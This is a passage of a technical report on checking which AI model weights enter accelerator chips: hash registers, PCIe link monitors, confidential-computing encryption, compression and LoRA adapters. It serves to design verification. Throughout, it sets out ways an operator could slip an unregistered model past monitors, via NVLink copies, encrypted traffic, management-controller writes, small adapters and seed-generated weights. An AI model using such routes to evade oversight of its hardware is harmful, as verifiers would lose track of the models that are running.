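With more detailed reference hashes, whoever runs the register has to do the work. The register could list the hash of every chip's share for each approved layout. A model that runs on one, two, four or eight chips would need 15 such hashes for each number format, and a new layout would need a new set. Hashes of tensors or tiles stay useful for longer because many layouts can share them. They also take up little space. Even 16 tile hashes for each of the 581 tensors in GPT2-XL, the largest model Gan and Ghodsi tested, would need less than 300 KB.

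Someone has to confirm that these hashes belong to the model the developer registered. The developer could publish them in the OMS signature, which has room for optional metadata. A verifier who doesn't trust the developer could have an isolated computer open the registered file, perform the load once and record the hashes. This would also handle conversions to other number formats, provided the conversion gives exactly the same result each time.

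The most workable combination is probably a register of tile hashes and a manifest for each load. The tile hashes would work for different numbers of chips, and with the manifest the monitor would not have to infer the layout.

### Can hashing keep up with the link?

The 60 GB example model crosses the H100's link in 0.94 seconds at 64 GB/s. Ordinary software on a CPU is far too slow to hash it in that time. Gan and Ghodsi report that GPT2-XL takes up to 26 seconds to hash on a CPU, depending on the hash function. Their copy of the model is 8.6 GB, so the slowest function hashes about 0.33 GB/s and would need about three minutes for the example model.

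Spoczynski and Melara suggest a higher speed for SHA-256. They estimate that a CPU would need 50 to 100 hours to hash 10,000 models of 50 GB each, which works out to 1.4 to 2.8 GB/s. Elsewhere they write that a 100 GB model can take several minutes, which implies a lower rate. These numbers are better read as rough estimates than as measurements.

A GPU hashes much faster than a CPU because it can process thousands of blocks at once. Gan and Ghodsi compared an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU, with a 64-core AMD processor. Their fastest Merkle-tree version was 11 to 269 times as fast as the CPU, with the largest gain for GPT2-XL and the SHA3 hash function. For SHA-256, which modern CPUs speed up with special instructions, the A6000 was at most 30 times as fast, and an A100 reached 52 times.

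If the 26 seconds is the CPU's time for SHA3, a gain of 269 times brings it down to about 0.1 seconds, or 89 GB/s:

| | Rate | Time for 60 GB |
|---|---|---|
| H100 host link, one direction | 64 GB/s | 0.94 s |
| CPU, slowest hash (Gan and Ghodsi) | 0.33 GB/s | 181 s |
| CPU, SHA-256 (estimate by Spoczynski and Melara) | 1.4–2.8 GB/s | 22–43 s |
| GPU, SHA3 (inferred from Gan and Ghodsi) | about 89 GB/s | about 0.7 s |

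On this estimate, a GPU could just keep up with the H100's link but not with the 128 GB/s of newer chips. Spoczynski and Melara claim that their design, which runs SHA-256 and SHA-384 on Intel GPUs, takes less than a millisecond per gigabyte, or more than 1,000 GB/s. But they also say that a 100 GB model takes seconds, when at that rate it would take less than a tenth of a second. For large models, their design can load one chunk at a time, hash it and free the memory, then build the Merkle tree from the stored hashes. A link monitor would work in much the same way, since it has no room to hold the whole model.

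Both of these systems hash the model on the accelerator because they are meant to protect an honest user from a tampered model. Spoczynski and Melara point out that if a model is checked on the CPU, someone could still alter it in the gap before the GPU receives it. A link monitor also narrows that gap, because it hashes the data on its way in. But software on the accelerator is a poor substitute for a monitor when the operator is dishonest, because the operator controls the chip that produces the hash.

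A monitor would therefore need its own hashing circuits. SHA-256 processes data in 64-byte pieces, with 64 rounds per piece. A simple circuit that completes one round per clock cycle processes one byte per cycle, or 1 GB/s at 1 GHz. Sixty-four of these circuits, each hashing a different block, could keep up with the H100's link, and 128 could keep up with the newer links. That seems modest for a dedicated chip, given how many SHA-256 circuits fit on a Bitcoin-mining chip.

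Encryption gives another indication of how much computation is required. Petrie and Aarne estimated the share of an H100's computing power needed to encrypt its traffic with AES-GCM, a standard method that also protects data against alteration. They assumed about 75 operations per byte and compared the total with the 1.98 × 10^15 8-bit operations the chip can perform each second. The estimated shares were about 3% for NVLink, 11% for HBM and 0.5% for PCIe.

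The printed formula for PCIe mistakenly uses the HBM's bandwidth of 3,000 GB/s, which would give 11% again. The stated result of 0.5% fits the 128 GB/s given for PCIe elsewhere. Loading a model uses only one direction of the link, so the corresponding figure would be about 0.25%.

These percentages are order-of-magnitude estimates for encryption, not hashing. The H100 reaches 1.98 × 10^15 operations a second only in matrix multiplication, which is of little use for encrypting or hashing. Still, the estimates suggest that cryptography at the speed of the host link needs very little hardware compared with the accelerator.

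Chip designers have already built circuits that process PCIe traffic at the link's full speed. *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (2022) describes an AI accelerator with built-in circuits that encrypt and decrypt this traffic at 32 GB/s, the speed of fourth-generation PCIe. The fifth generation doubles that to 64 GB/s. Nobody seems to have demonstrated a device that sorts packets into tensors and hashes them at that speed, and the sorting may be harder than the hashing.

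A slower monitor could still be useful if the operator agreed to load models at the monitor's speed. At 2 GB/s, loading a model would take 30 seconds instead of one. The delay would hardly matter to an operator who loads a model once a day, but it would be a nuisance to one who switches models every few minutes.

The monitor could also hash a random sample of the blocks. Petrie and Aarne suggest random checks of this kind for an interlock that cannot process all its traffic. Hashing 600 of the 60,000 blocks, chosen unpredictably, would almost certainly expose a different model or a thorough retraining, but it would miss a change to a single block 99 times out of 100.

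### Mismatches without cheating

A hash matches completely or not at all, so even a trivial error produces a mismatch. PCIe detects damaged packets and sends them again, and a monitor that includes both copies in the hash, or misses a packet, will get the wrong result. If a monitor lost only one packet in a billion, about 11% of 60 GB loads would contain an error. A fleet of 10,000 chips that each loaded the model once a day would then produce about 1,100 false alarms daily. If resolving each one took an inspector an hour, the work would occupy about 140 people full time.

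Most of these alarms would be easy to clear automatically. A Merkle tree confines the error to one or two blocks, and the operator could send those blocks again or repeat the whole load. Having the verifier ignore mismatches in one or two blocks would be riskier, because a 1 MB block contains 500,000 parameters at 2 bytes each, and changing that many might be enough to alter the model's behaviour.

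Software changes cause a different kind of false alarm. An update that joins two tensors or pads them differently would make every chip in the fleet fail the check on the same day. Running a new model version before its developer has registered it could do the same. The operator can prevent both by registering the new layout or version before using it, though this slows down every update.

One of Petrie and Aarne's design goals is that false positives be infrequent. They roughly guess that a cost increase of 1–2% would be a significant burden in ordinary circumstances, and 5% if regulations required the system. A false alarm is more disruptive with an interlock that blocks unregistered models, because the chip stands idle until someone resolves the alarm. A passive monitor lets the chip keep working, but inspectors would learn to ignore frequent alarms, which would make cheating easier to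 hide.

Number formats cause the hardest cases. Two programs that convert the same model from 16 to 8 bits may round a few values differently in every tensor. The resulting models would behave almost identically, yet nearly all of their blocks could have different hashes. Further training can also change nearly every block, so the verifier could not tell from the mismatches whether the model had been trained further or just converted differently. It would need to compare the weights themselves, and the prover would have to hand them over to an isolated computer that both sides accept.

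## Do all the weights cross a link that the monitor can read?

The monitor described so far reads unencrypted data on its way from host memory to the accelerator over PCIe. Servers have other routes into the accelerator's memory, and some bypass PCIe. On recent NVIDIA GPUs, the operator can also encrypt the PCIe traffic, so the bytes the monitor reads match no registered model.

### Other ways into HBM

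Gan and Ghodsi hash models on the GPU partly because of GPUDirect, a family of NVIDIA technologies that move data into GPU memory without passing it through the CPU. GPUDirect Storage reads directly from a drive, and GPUDirect RDMA (remote direct memory access) takes data from another device, such as a network card.

In an ordinary server, data loaded from a drive still enters the GPU through the GPU's own PCIe connection. But a PCIe switch can pass it from the drive to the GPU without sending it up to the CPU, so a monitor at the CPU's end of the link may miss it. Software that hashes files in host memory would also miss it, but a monitor right next to the GPU would detect it.

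NVLink, the connection between GPUs, is a bigger problem. In an eight-GPU server, one GPU can load the weights over PCIe and copy them to the other seven over NVLink, which an honest operator might do just to save time. The H100's NVLink carries about 450 GB/s in each direction, so copying the 60 GB example model takes about 0.13 seconds. The PCIe monitors of the other seven GPUs would record nothing, although all eight GPUs would then hold the model.

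NVLink-C2C, the fast link between NVIDIA's own processors and its GPUs, also bypasses PCIe. NVIDIA puts the processor and the GPUs on the same module, so there is no slot or cable where a verifier could insert a monitor. The verifier could instead monitor the links that carry data from disks and the network to the processor. But host memory would then be inside the monitored area, and a model could be stored there for days before the GPU loaded it.

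The table lists which monitors would see each transfer:

| Route into HBM | Monitor at the CPU's end of PCIe | Monitor at the GPU's end of PCIe | Monitor in the network card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host memory, over PCIe | Yes | Yes | No |
| Local drive, by GPUDirect Storage | Depends on the server | Yes | No |
| Network card, by GPUDirect RDMA | Depends on the server | Yes | Yes |
| Another GPU, over NVLink | No | No | No |
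| Host memory, over NVLink-C2C | No | No | No |

No single monitoring position covers everything. It is probably easier to treat all the GPUs sharing an NVLink network as one unit and monitor every link into it than to monitor every data port of every chip, because NVLink and NVLink-C2C are the fastest ports and the hardest to reach. For an eight-GPU H100 server, this means monitoring eight PCIe links. In an NVL72 rack, 72 GPUs share one NVLink network, so the unit is the whole rack, including its processors' memory.

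This weakens the load claim, because the monitors can show that a model entered the rack but not which chips received it. It affects exclusivity less, because if only registered models have entered the rack since it was powered up, no chip in it can have received an unregistered one from outside, whatever the GPUs sent each other. That inference fails if even one GPU is unmonitored, since that GPU could take in an unregistered model and pass it to all the others in a fraction of a second.

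Even a slow connection could let weights bypass the monitor. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that an attacker may reach a GPU's settings through the baseboard management controller, a small computer that administrators use to control a server remotely. If the controller could also write to HBM, a 100 KB/s connection could load a 5 GB model in 14 hours. To establish that weights enter only through the monitored link, a verifier would need evidence that the controller can't write to HBM.

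### What encryption hides

Confidential computing protects data from whoever runs the machine it is on. It relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), which is isolated by hardware and can attest what software was loaded into it. NVIDIA introduced confidential computing for GPUs with the H100. The company keeps much of the system secret, so Gu and colleagues reconstructed how it works from patents, open-source drivers and experiments on an H100.

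NVIDIA's design treats PCIe as untrusted and encrypts the traffic on it, because an attacker could otherwise read or alter that traffic. Gu and colleagues note that this encryption makes it harder to steal models by snooping on the link, as Zhu and colleagues did. It also hinders a verifier's monitor, which reads the link in the same way as a snooper.

The GPU's driver runs inside a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the host's operating system cannot read. At start-up, the driver and a processor on the GPU agree on a master secret, from which they derive the keys for that session. To send weights, NVIDIA's software encrypts them inside the virtual machine and puts them in a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary memory that the GPU can read. The GPU fetches the encrypted data by DMA and decrypts it. On the H100, the weights are then stored unencrypted in HBM.

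The encryption method is AES-GCM. It turns the key and a number called the initialisation vector (IV) into a long stream of random-looking bits. The sender flips each bit of the data where the stream has a 1 and leaves it alone where the stream has a 0. The receiver generates the same stream and flips the bits back. Suppose the same byte of weights crosses the link twice:

| | Weights | Stream | Sent over the link |
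|---|---|---|---|
| First load | 10110010 | 01101100 | 11011110 |
| Second load | 10110010 | 11100001 | 01010011 |

According to *PipeLLM* (2024), a paper on speeding up these transfers, the virtual machine and the GPU start from the same IV and increase it after every transfer. The encrypted stream therefore differs even when the operator loads the same model twice in one session, and each new session also uses a new key. A hash of the encrypted data identifies only that one load and won't match a hash of the model.

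The verifier can't solve this by asking the operator to reuse the same IV. If two different pieces of data share a stream, anyone who compares the encrypted versions can see exactly which bits of the originals differ. Petrie and Aarne add that even one repeated IV could let an attacker infer the secret key.

A monitor without the key can still measure how much data arrived and when. If only 5 GB have entered a chip since it was powered up, the chip can't have received an ordinary 60 GB copy of the example model. This can rule out some models, but it can't distinguish between two models of the same size.

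Encryption also slows loading. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured about 10 GB/s for large transfers to a B200, because a single CPU core does all the encryption for each GPU. Using 16 threads lowered the rate to 5.4 GB/s. At 10 GB/s, the example model takes six seconds to load instead of one or less, and a monitor would need only ten of the simple SHA-256 circuits described earlier to keep up.

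Once the model is loaded, encryption slows it only slightly. Asad and Grunseid found that encryption reduced throughput by about 1–3% when serving models on a well-configured system, and by 10–13% when training on eight GPUs. Poorly configured systems lost 30–40%. Both work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from low numbers, but they compared runs on the same machine and changed only whether confidential mode was on. If the slowdown is really this small, many operators may leave encryption on all the time.

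Newer hardware may remove the slowdown in loading as well. PCIe's optional IDE (integrity and data encryption) feature encrypts packets in the link hardware instead of in software. *ACAI* (Sridhara, Bertschi and colleagues) counts three copies of the data and two software encryption steps for each transfer through a bounce buffer. The paper's own design, which uses hardware encryption, needs one copy and no software encryption. Without the slowdown, a monitor would again have to hash at the link's full speed.

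They also warn that the hypervisor, the software that runs a server's virtual machines, can get the IDE keys. This is a serious flaw for a customer who doesn't trust the cloud provider, but it could give a verifier a convenient way to obtain the keys from an operator who has agreed to hand them over.

Confidential mode may reduce the number of routes. *PipeLLM* and similar work concern single GPUs, but *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that the H100 doesn't protect NVLink, so H100s that need protection have to communicate through the host. Their traffic would cross PCIe, where a monitor could at least record it. Blackwell GPUs also encrypt NVLink, so they can exchange data directly.

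### Handing over the key, or opening the record later

The most direct solution is to give the monitor the session keys. It could then decrypt its copy of the traffic and hash the weights as before. The operator couldn't hide an unregistered model by supplying a false key, because decrypting with that key would produce noise that matched nothing in the register.

Gu and colleagues found that data reaches the GPU by several paths, each with its own format, and that separate keys protect different channels. The monitor would need all of these keys, plus every new key when a session restarts. It should also only read a copy of the traffic, because in AES-GCM the key that decrypts data can also produce valid encrypted data. A monitor placed in the path could therefore alter the weights without the GPU detecting the change.

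The monitor can also work without a key, like Cankaya's taps. It hashes the encrypted data and signs the result, while the operator keeps the session keys and IVs. If the verifier later asks about a load, the operator brings the keys and IVs to an isolated computer, along with the registered model and the manifest for that load. The computer encrypts the model again with the same keys and IVs, hashes the output and compares it with the signed hash. AES-GCM always gives the same result for the same key, IV and data, so a match confirms that this model crossed the link.

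This check requires storing the keys, the IVs and the manifest, but not the encrypted traffic. To pass off a different model as the registered one, the operator would have to find a key whose keystream turns the registered weights into exactly the 60 GB that the monitor recorded, which is infeasible. The operator could claim to have lost the keys, so the verifier would have to treat a missing key as a failed check.

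Asad and Grunseid put the limit for AES-GCM with 256-bit keys at about 13.9 GB/s for one CPU core. At that rate, encrypting the example model again takes about 4.3 seconds. If 10,000 chips each load the model once a day, a single core could check a day's loads in about 12 hours.

One practical obstacle is that NVIDIA's software would need a way to export keys that it normally keeps inside the confidential virtual machine. The same keys might also protect users' prompts, unless the operator starts a new session after loading the weights. Since the check happens afterwards, it can't stop an unregistered model from running.

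The remaining option is for the trusted environment to measure the weights itself after decrypting them. The verifier then relies on the environment's attestation instead of a link monitor.

### A controller that decrypts on the way in

*ccAI* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller built to bring confidential computing to older accelerators that can't decrypt data themselves. The controller sits between the server's PCIe port and the accelerator. Software in the user's virtual machine encrypts the data, and the controller decrypts it and sends it unencrypted to the accelerator over a short internal PCIe connection. The controller encrypts the results on the way back, and the software decrypts them.

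To protect the plain data, Wang and colleagues propose sealing the controller and the accelerator in a chassis with pressure and temperature sensors. A security module checks the controller's firmware at startup and signs a report for the user. The report also covers the sensor readings, so the user can check remotely whether someone has opened the chassis.

The controller uses each packet's type, sender, receiver and address to choose one of four actions. It blocks packets from unauthorised senders and lets harmless ones, such as interrupts, through. It checks ordinary commands and program code only to make sure nobody has altered them. For packets that carry model parameters, user data or results, it also decrypts or encrypts the contents.

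This design is very close to a link monitor. The controller holds the unencrypted weights just before they reach the chip, and it already has circuits for encryption and integrity checks. To serve as a monitor, it would need to hash the weights and sign the result, which Wang and colleagues do not propose. It would also need to separate weights from prompts, because it puts both in the same packet class.

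The prototype runs on an FPGA. Packet filtering takes up about 5% of the logic the prototype uses, and packet processing, including encryption, takes up about 80%. Sorting packets into four broad classes evidently takes little logic, but we can't tell from this how hard it would be to sort them into tensors.

Wang and colleagues tested the prototype with five accelerators from three companies, without changing the applications or the accelerators' drivers. They report an overhead of 0.05% to 5.67%, but in one of their tests, Llama 2 7B took 6.13% longer to produce its first token on an NVIDIA A100 with a 512-token prompt. Without their optimisations, responses took roughly ten times as long. The tests timed responses to prompts, not the loading of weights, when a link monitor would have the most work to do.

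The A100's PCIe link is also half as fast as the H100's. Each controller serves one accelerator, and the prototype doesn't support NVIDIA's SXM modules, which mount directly on the server board. Large AI clusters use many of these modules, connected by NVLink. ccAI is evidence that the idea works on a PCIe card, but much of the engineering for those clusters still has to be done.

### Decrypting inside the chip

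Graphcore's IPU (Intelligence Processing Unit) is the accelerator mentioned earlier that encrypts and decrypts PCIe traffic at the link's full speed. *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2023) describes the extensions that make this possible, called ITX. ITX puts encryption engines on the chip between the PCIe connection and the processor cores, with two engines for each direction. The security extensions together take up less than 1% of the chip.

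With ITX, the host never needs access to the unencrypted weights. The model's developer compiles the program and encrypts it, together with the initial weights, in their own secure environment. A separate security chip on the accelerator board then signs a report about the accelerator's state and the job it is about to run. After checking the report, the developer and any data providers release their keys to the security chip, which installs them in the encryption engines. Unlike NVIDIA's system, ITX doesn't require a TEE on the host's CPU.

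A monitor between the host and the chip would see the data only in encrypted form, but this data is easier to recognise than NVIDIA's. The developer encrypts it before the job starts, in frames of up to 1 KB. If the developer reuses the encrypted package and key, the bytes will be the same every time. Each frame also begins with an unencrypted IV that contains its position in the stream, so a monitor could put the frames in order without the key.

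A verifier could therefore register the hash of the encrypted package. Someone would have to decrypt the package once, in an isolated room, to confirm that it contains the registered model. After that, a monitor could recognise each load without reading the weights. But everyone who uses the package depends on the same key, so if that key leaked, attackers could decrypt any copy of the package they had taken.

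In ITX, the chip is also meant to hash the program after decrypting it and stop if the hash doesn't match the one in the job's manifest, though the prototype doesn't yet do this. The hash covers the program but not the weights, which arrive in separate encrypted streams with authentication tags that would reveal any change. These tags show that the data came from someone with the key, which is enough for the developer but not for a verifier who doesn't trust the developer.

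Vaswani and colleagues measured ITX's overhead by training image-recognition networks on a development board. Training took 3% longer for the largest network (1,123 seconds instead of 1,089) and 58% longer for the smallest. Almost all of the overhead came from setting up and closing the secure environment, so it should matter little in jobs that last for days. Encrypting data during the run accounted for only 4% of the overhead.

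The test used one chip at reduced speed, and the prototype doesn't encrypt the links between chips. This gap is significant because an IPU has only about 900 MB of on-chip memory, so the 60 GB example model would need at least 67 IPUs unless they kept fetching parts of it from the host. If they did, the weights would cross the host link repeatedly, and a monitor would have many chances to see them.

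### Secret weights and outside inspectors

Developers have good reason to object to a monitor that can read their weights, because a stolen model can't be recalled. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) cites a RAND report that defines five levels of security for model weights. The top two are for models whose theft would be dangerous, and are meant to withstand attackers up to the most capable states.

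For these models, RAND strongly recommends keeping the weights encrypted with a key created and stored inside a TEE. The code in the TEE should be audited and signed. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that, for the most dangerous models, even the developer might not have direct access to the weights. Giving the key to a monitor on every chip would undo much of this protection, because in a fleet of 10,000 chips, a thief might need to break into only one of the 10,000 monitors.

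The case for inspection is that the encryption that protects valuable weights also hides an unregistered model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the key that decrypts the weights, which would give a verifier a useful list of the declared loads. But an operator can load an undeclared model using a different key, and that load would not appear in the log.

NVIDIA's attestation depends on a secret that the company burns into each GPU during manufacture, so relying on it brings back the problem of finding hardware that rival states both trust.

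A monitor that holds the key may also be less dangerous than it sounds, provided its only output is one 32-byte hash per load. Even if every hash were secretly a fragment of the weights, a fleet of 10,000 chips that each loaded the model once a day would leak 320 KB a day, and leaking all 60 GB would take more than 500 years. As with Cankaya's taps, the operator could also recompute the hashes and notice the first false one. The main danger is that someone hides a transmitter in the monitor or steals the device, a risk that guards and inspections can reduce.

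Who should hold the key depends on who is hiding the weights from whom. A developer whose model runs in someone else's data centre mainly worries about the operator, so decrypting the weights inside the chip suits it best. This also suits a customer who trusts the chip's maker. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest letting all parties read the code that handles the decrypted weights and check that the running program was built from that code. An outsider can then learn what the code does with the weights without seeing the weights themselves.

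Between rival states, it seems better to hash the encrypted traffic and decrypt it later. The monitors would hold nothing worth stealing, and the weights would be exposed to one isolated computer instead of thousands of devices. The verifier wouldn't have to trust NVIDIA's attestation to confirm what crossed the link.

Exclusivity would still be hard to prove. The operator would have to account for all the other encrypted traffic, since an unregistered model could be hidden among the prompts. Opening every prompt from a large fleet would be a huge task and would expose users' private data to the isolated computer. The verifier would probably settle for opening a random sample, along with any transfer large enough to contain a model.

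## What if the chip derives its weights from what it was sent?

If monitors cover every link into the chip and can read everything that crosses, the verifier knows exactly which bytes the chip received. But the chip can compute different bytes from these and use the results as weights. Some of these conversions are routine, such as unpacking a compressed file, but others produce a model that nobody has registered.

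### Data, code and everything else

The weights in use are the result of a computation:

W = f(x, c, s)

W is the weights in use, x is the data the host sent, and c is the code the chip ran on that data. The letter s covers anything else that affects the result, such as a random seed or values that earlier work left in memory. The function f is the computation the chip performs when it runs the code.

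A hash of x determines W only if the verifier also knows c and s, and only if someone can recompute f and get exactly the same result. Suppose the host sends a chip two weights, 3 and 5:

| Code | Numbers already in memory | Weights in use |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the weights | Any | 3, 5 |
| Double the weights | Any | 6, 10 |
| Add the numbers in memory | 1, −4 | 4, 1 |
| Add the numbers in memory | 0, 2 | 3, 7 |

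The monitor records the same hash in all four cases. When the code adds numbers s from memory to the data x it was sent, the result can be any weights W, because s can be W − x. So a hash of x alone doesn't rule out any model.

The verifier can keep track of s by starting from a known state, for instance by having the operator switch the chip off and on to clear its memory. From then on, the memory's contents depend only on the data and code that arrive, so a complete record of the traffic determines s in principle. One gap in the record leaves s uncertain until the next restart. Petrie and Aarne also warn that any internal state the verifier can't access or trust would make such checks difficult.

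If the verifier has accounted for everything except n bits, the chip can end up with at most 2^n different sets of weights. This limit is weak on its own, since 32 unknown bytes already allow about 10^77 sets. But a particular trained model normally takes gigabytes to describe, and those gigabytes have to cross the link unless the chip does the training itself.

One remedy is to add the hashes of each model's compressed, converted or otherwise derived forms to its entry in the register. How well this works depends on how the chip derives its weights. Compression, rounding and encryption mostly cause false alarms, because an honest operator's data matches nothing in the register. Adapters and weight-generating networks can cause false matches, because the registered model crosses the link but the chip then computes with different weights.

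### Compressed, rounded and encrypted copies

Lossless compression is the easiest case. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (Zhang, Sui and colleagues, 2025) describes DFloat11, a compressed format for weights in BFloat16, the 16-bit number format most large language models use. Each BFloat16 number has 1 bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent and 7 for the digits. In real models, only about 40 of the 256 possible exponents occur, and some are far more common than others, so the 8 exponent bits hold only about 2.6 bits of information. DFloat11 gives common exponents short codes and leaves the sign and digit bits unchanged, so each weight takes about 11 bits on average.

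At that rate, about 42 GB cross the link for the 60 GB example model. The weights stay compressed in HBM, and the GPU unpacks one layer at a time, uses it and discards the unpacked copy. The outputs are bit-for-bit identical to the original model's. Zhang and colleagues compressed Llama 3.1 405B from 811.71 GB to 551.22 GB, so it could run on a server with eight 80 GB GPUs.

An operator whose GPU doesn't have enough memory for the whole model could instead keep part of it on the host and send that part over whenever the GPU needs it. Zhang and colleagues found that DFloat11 generates tokens 1.9 to 38.8 times as fast as this method. Compression therefore also removes repeated transfers that a monitor could have hashed.

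A register can handle compressed weights well. Someone unpacks the compressed file once on an isolated computer, confirms that it gives exactly the registered weights, and adds the compressed file's hash to the register. The only difficulty is that the same data can have many valid compressed forms, so the register would have to list each one in use or require one compressor with fixed settings.

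NVIDIA has built a decompression engine into the hardware of some Blackwell GPUs. The engine is part of the circuitry that copies data, so it can unpack compressed data arriving over PCIe on the way into memory. NVIDIA's documentation page *Decompression Engine* lists a top speed of 600 GB/s, several times what PCIe can deliver, and support for common formats such as LZ4 and Deflate. Because the engine is a fixed circuit, the verifier mostly needs to know the format. But on the B200, ordinary GPU software decompresses any piece of data larger than 4 MB, and the verifier then needs to know that software's code too. A 60 GB model would need to be split into about 15,000 pieces to stay under the limit.

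Quantisation is harder because it loses information by rounding the weights. Blackwell GPUs can compute with 4-bit numbers, which have only 16 possible values, so small groups of weights share a scale factor. NVIDIA calls its version micro-tensor scaling. If a group's scale is 0.02 and a weight's 4-bit value is 3, the chip computes with 0.06. With an 8-bit scale for every 16 weights, the format takes 4.5 bits per weight, and the example model shrinks to about 17 GB. Operators have good reason to use such formats, since Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* lists the B200's peak speed as more than four times as high with 4-bit numbers as with BFloat16.

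The chip's part of the work is simple to recompute, since it's one multiplication per weight. Showing that the 17 GB file comes from the registered model is harder. *SeedLM* (Shafipour, Harrison and colleagues, 2024) says that most recent compression methods for language models need calibration data, which is sample text used to work out which weights matter most and how to round them. To repeat the conversion, the verifier would need the same text, the same software and arithmetic that gives the same result every time.

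A looser test checks that every weight is within one rounding step of the original. The operator can still choose whether to round each weight up or down, which leaves 30 billion bits (3.75 GB) of freedom. So a model that passes has weights close to the originals, but it may still behave differently.

Rounding done in good faith can still change a model's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues cite an 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 405B that scored 1277 for coding on LLM Arena, where people compare models' answers, against 1293 for the original. A small reasoning model's average on several tests fell from 48.82% to 44.29%. They were promoting a lossless method, and they acknowledge that benchmark studies often find 8-bit quantisation fairly safe. Still, a regulator that requires safety tests could reasonably test the quantised copy and register it as a separate model, so that nobody has to prove where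 it came from.

With encryption, the full 60 GB cross the link and s is a key of perhaps 32 bytes. The encrypted form changes with every load, so a register can't list it, but a verifier who gets the key afterwards can check the load as described earlier. Operators can also encrypt data with their own software, whatever the hardware does, so the verifier would need the key to any large transfer it can't read.

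### A large model with a small adapter

In all these cases, an unregistered model at least produces a mismatch. An adapter is more troublesome because the registered model crosses the link unchanged. An adapter is a small file of corrections that developers train instead of retraining the whole model. *LoRA* (2021), short for low-rank adaptation, describes a popular way to make one:

W′ = W + BA

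W is one of the model's weight matrices. B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one, both much smaller than W. Their shared dimension, the rank, determines how many numbers the adapter contains.

The 30-billion-parameter example model could plausibly have 64 layers of width 6,144. Suppose a rank-16 adapter corrects two square matrices in each layer:

- Each matrix needs 2 × 16 × 6,144 = 196,608 numbers.
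- The 128 matrices together need about 25 million numbers.
- At 2 bytes each, the adapter takes up 50 MB, or 0.08% of the 60 GB model.

These 25 million numbers can change all 4.8 billion weights in the 128 matrices. The 50 MB adapter crosses the H100's link in less than a millisecond. Checking the volume of traffic could expose a second model disguised as prompts, but it is of little use against an adapter, because at the 100,000 tokens a second assumed earlier, a chip receives 50 MB of genuine prompts about every two minutes.

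A small adapter can also greatly change what a model does. Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2023), in *VeRA*, trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama to follow instructions by adjusting only 1.6 million numbers. Such training turns a program that continues text into one that answers requests.

The chip can apply an adapter by adding BA to W once and overwriting the old weights, or by leaving W alone and adding the adapter's contribution separately each time it runs the model. An operator with many customers may prefer the second method because services can share most of the parameters and switch quickly between tasks, as *LoRA* notes. The registered model then stays in memory unchanged, while each customer gets answers from a different modified version.

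A difference file serves the same purpose without the low-rank structure, by listing the positions and new values of the weights that changed. With 5 bytes for each position and 2 for each value, 50 MB would hold about 7 million changes, far fewer than the 4.8 billion an adapter can make. If every weight changed, the file could be as large as the model.

A register can list adapters, and should list them separately from the models they modify. Hashing the merged weights would be unreliable because two programs may add the products in a different order and round some results differently. Storage is not an obstacle, since a million 32-byte hashes take up only 32 MB. By comparison, Kopiczko and colleagues calculate that a rank-16 LoRA adapter for GPT-3 takes 288 MB, so storing one for each of a million users would take 275 TB.

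The main work is deciding which adapters to approve. Someone has to test each one with its base model, and customers may train new ones every day. Operators can also combine adapters. Twenty approved adapters allow about a million combinations, and testing each adapter alone reveals little about how they behave together. Software usually also multiplies BA by a scale factor, so changing that factor changes the weights even if the base and adapter stay the same.

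### Weights that grow from a seed

A pseudorandom generator turns a short number, the seed, into a long stream of numbers that look random. The same seed always gives the same stream, so a chip can store the seed and regenerate the stream when needed.

SeedLM, a method by Shafipour and colleagues, compresses trained models by storing pseudorandom seeds and a few coefficients in place of the weights. It divides the weights into small blocks and tries every possible seed for each block, which means 65,535 candidates with 16-bit seeds. Each seed produces a small matrix U of pseudorandom numbers, and the software looks for the coefficients t that bring U × t closest to the original block. It keeps only the best seed and its coefficients.

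Each weight takes (K + 4 + 4P) / C bits, where K is the length of the seed in bits, P is the number of coefficients and C is the number of weights in the block. The 4 added to K is the number of bits that hold a shared scale. With 16-bit seeds, three coefficients and blocks of eight weights, this gives (16 + 4 + 12) / 8 = 4 bits, so 15 GB would cross the link for the example model. Shafipour and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B kept about 97.9% of its accuracy at 4 bits, averaged over several tests.

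A verifier can treat SeedLM in the register like any other form of quantisation. It has an advantage over most other methods because the conversion needs no calibration data and Shafipour and colleagues describe their algorithm as deterministic. But the verifier has to know how the generator works, because the same 15 GB fed into a different generator would give different weights.

VeRA applies the idea to adapters. It replaces B and A with two random matrices that all the layers share. For each weight matrix being adapted, it trains only two short lists of numbers, which scale the rows and columns of the random matrices. The chip can generate the random matrices from a seed, so it doesn't have to receive them. For the 128 matrices in the worked example, this shrinks the adapter from 50 MB to about 1.6 MB. Kopiczko and colleagues compared VeRA with LoRA on a set of language tests using the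 RoBERTa model. VeRA's average score was the same as LoRA's with the large version (87.8) and slightly lower with the small version (85.2 against 86.6).

A register could list a VeRA adapter by hashing the trained numbers, the seed and the generator together. If the hash left out the seed, a match would cover only a small part of what determines the correction.

In the extreme case, almost nothing crosses the link, because a 32-byte seed can determine all 30 billion initial weights of a new model, or 60 GB of numbers. The chip might not even need to receive the seed if it can read a clock or has its own source of random numbers. A verifier can't list every possible seed, but one who knows the seed, the generator and the order in which the software fills the matrices can regenerate the weights and compare them.

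A freshly generated model is useless until someone trains it, and training on the chip is a separate problem. However, Kopiczko and colleagues cite research showing that random networks contain smaller networks that perform well without any training. Somebody would still have to find the smaller network and tell the chip which weights to keep. At one bit per weight, those instructions would take up 3.75 GB for a model of this size, so the useful information would have to cross the link anyway.

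### Networks that generate weights

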